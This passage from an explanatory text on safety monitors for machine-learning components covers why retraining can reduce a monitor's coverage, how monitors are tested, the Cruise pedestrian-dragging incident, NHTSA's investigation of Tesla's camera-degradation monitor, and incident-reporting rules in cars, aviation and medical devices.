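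The 1% means different things in the two calculations. In the first, it was a frequency that engineers could measure by counting missed failures. Here it is a degree of doubt about one design. Engineers can reduce that doubt through proof, review and long operation without a failure, but they cannot get the figure directly from a test report. A sceptic could reasonably ask how anyone can tell 1% doubt from 5%.

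Engineers' doubts about the two channels may also be connected, since the same misunderstanding of the requirements could make both fail. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a third number, the probability of such a common flaw. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the bound doubles, and further work on either channel alone hardly improves it. They also consider the opposite failure, in which a monitor acts when it should not, because this can be dangerous in an aircraft.

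The argument favours simple safeguards, such as the fallback switch of a Simplex system. A deep network that monitors another deep network cannot plausibly be perfect. Even the LiDAR algorithm in Perception Simplex can be perfect only for obstacles tall enough to be covered by its guarantee, so the bound does not apply to shorter ones.

### Retraining and the failures that remain

A monitor's coverage, the share of hazardous situations in which it prevents the accident, depends on which failures the component produces. Suppose a component has 100 failures in some period. The monitor catches 90% of the 80 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. Further training removes most of the easy failures, and in one version it adds a few hard ones:

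| | Easy failures | Hard failures | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| After training, no new hard failures | 10 | 20 | 37% | 19 |
| After training, ten new hard failures | 10 | 30 | 30% | 28 |

In the last row, the component fails 60% less often than before, and the system has more accidents.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained one end-to-end driving network by reinforcement learning and saved it at five stages. The monitor was conventional software that tracked obstacles using LiDAR, which the network did not use, and triggered emergency braking. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds.

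Their test procedure recovers the masked outcomes that a hospital cannot see. They first let the car drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, but enabled its brakes only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Otherwise an early false alarm could have slowed the car, and it might never have met the hazard. In the lightest traffic, the results were:

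| Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

Version 5 was by far the best driver without the monitor, but with it, version 5 crashed slightly more often than version 2. The gap was widest with twice as many vehicles on the road, where version 5 had 26% fewer crashes than version 2 when neither used the monitor and 18% more when both did. Across all traffic levels, the monitored car averaged 0.154 crashes per km with version 2 and 0.174 with version 5. An engineer who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 for version 5.

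Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. The network still drove very badly, and they trained it only once, so another training run might show a different pattern. The network's improvement also doesn't fully explain the changes in coverage, because coverage fell between versions 2 and 3 even though the network got worse. The monitor was also far too sensitive for a real car. With version 5, it raised false alarms on 0.6% of simulation steps, or one every 17 seconds on average. Some of these may have been early warnings of a real crash, because any alarm more than two seconds before the crash counted as false. With a threshold that produced fewer false alarms, the monitor would probably have had lower coverage with every version.

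This experiment suggests that engineers have to retest the complete system after every update to the component, which is expensive. They would prefer to measure a monitor's coverage once and multiply it by the failure rate of each new version. The value of s in the activation formula is also no longer valid after an update. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training a network on its monitor's alarms would make the loss of coverage worse. This seems likely, because the alarms supply examples of the very failures that the monitor can already catch.

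### Testing the monitor itself

A monitor that has stopped running produces no alerts, just like one that has nothing to report. Suppose a monitor's software fails unnoticed about once in 10,000 hours. If engineers test it every 100 hours, a fault stays hidden for 50 hours on average, and the monitor is not working about 0.5% of the time. Testing it at the start of each one-hour trip reduces this to 0.005%. ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, sets targets for such latent faults in hardware. At its strictest level, the design should reveal at least 90% of them or make them harmless.

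A learned monitor's self-test might replay a few stored images with known answers. Passing it shows that the software runs and the weights are intact, but the monitor in the fog example would pass every morning and still miss half the failures in fog.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt the component's inputs or outputs to test whether the monitor responds. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 1% of failures, they need it to catch 299 in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A component that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands would take about 300,000 demands to produce that many failures, and someone would have to find them all, whereas injection produces them in an afternoon. However, the result applies only to the injected faults, and the monitor in the example would miss nothing in a test set without fog.

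The test should also check that the mitigation takes effect. If the brake controller is disconnected from the brakes, the monitor can pass by sending the controller an alarm, but the brakes won't engage.

Diversity makes shared failures less likely, but it is hard to tell by how much. In one experiment, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran a million tests on each. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because different programmers found the same inputs difficult. Shared training data poses a similar risk for learned components. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robotics, adds that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or a power supply. The monitor in the CARLA study had its own sensor and algorithm,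 but its coverage still fell by a quarter.

### A mitigation for the wrong collision

A safeguard can also do harm while working as designed, if the system has misread the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. It then drove forward about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h, with the woman trapped underneath.

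The engineering firm Exponent carried out the technical investigation, which Cruise published in January 2024. It found that the software had classified the frontal collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to stay where it was after some collisions and to pull over after others to avoid blocking the road. Because the software had registered a side impact, the car pulled over. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. The car stopped for good only after its diagnostics detected an imbalance between the wheels caused by her body.

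Pulling over is a sensible mitigation when nobody is in the way. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the related point that stopping may be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. No response is safe in every situation, so a system has to check that its chosen response suits the current one, and keep checking while it carries out the response. The Cruise car had detected the woman before it hit her. A rule that kept the car stationary until it had accounted for every person detected near it just before a collision would probably have prevented the dragging, however the software classified the impact. The rule would sometimes make a car block a street unnecessarily, which is a serious problem when an ambulance is behind it, but a remote operator could then look at the camera images before the car moved.

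Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed how they respond after a collision. Its first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, described the collision but left out the dragging, so anyone relying on them would not have learned that the mitigation had failed. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

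### Degraded cameras at Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a monitor meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras. The mitigation is a warning to the driver, who then has to take over.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD in the crashes under review either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes like these, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

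That looks like a shared failure. Glare that makes the detector miss a car may also make a monitor that uses the same images miss the glare's effects. An alert just before impact is also of little use. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so an alert about a stationary obstacle has to come nearly four seconds before the car would hit it.

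However, investigators cannot tell from crashes alone how often the monitor fails. When it gives a timely warning and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate, so even if the monitor caught 99% of dangerous conditions, every crash on file could involve one it missed. With records of the warnings that worked, they could calculate the failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

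Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The crash had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the monitor falls short both before and after the update. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which is not yet a finding of a defect. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant safety problem.

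Parts of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, list the kind of information needed to evaluate a monitor. The agency asks for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the detector, the alarm thresholds, and the amount of fog, glare and dust in the training data. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured stretch of road after the stretch first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue the alert.

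Two of the requests concern the balance between false alarms and missed dangers. Tesla has to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and say whether the monitor then missed more real cases. It also has to explain why, in 2024, it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also fail to notice real ones. Counting alerts would not reveal this problem, because the monitor would activate just as often.

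NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers, including the one on missed cases, but the performance counts were still due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Outsiders may never see the figures. When Land Line looked at the agency's page on the case, nearly all of the 55 documents there were fully redacted or were requests for redaction.

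### Duties after deployment

The Tesla case began with crash reports required by US law. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, manufacturers must report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was active shortly beforehand. In June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) alleged "dangerous gaps" in the agency's collection of such data. One gap is built into the order, which covers only crashes and so doesn't record how often a safeguard prevents one. UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping, goes somewhat further. It requires manufacturers to have a process for monitoring safety-relevant incidents in service, correct any weaknesses this reveals, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

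Aviation has the longest experience of monitoring events that ended well. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers and organisations to report listed occurrences within 72 hours, including many that hurt nobody. International rules also require airlines to run a flight data analysis programme for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. Analysts search the recordings of ordinary flights for events such as unstable approaches and late corrections, so they can find mitigations that nobody thought worth reporting. For learned components, under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, applicants should plan which data to record for a continuous safety assessment. The paper is guidance and covers systems that assist or work with a human.

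Medical device makers in the EU must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This trend rule resembles a safety performance indicator, with a threshold the manufacturer sets in advance.

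US medical device rules come closest to covering a failure that a mitigation has made harmless. Manufacturers must report within 30 days any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it did not harm the patient this time. For a risk model, someone would first have to recognise the malfunction. If a doctor overrules a low sepsis score and treats the patient, who then recovers, the record shows a low score followed by a good outcome, which can make the score look correct.
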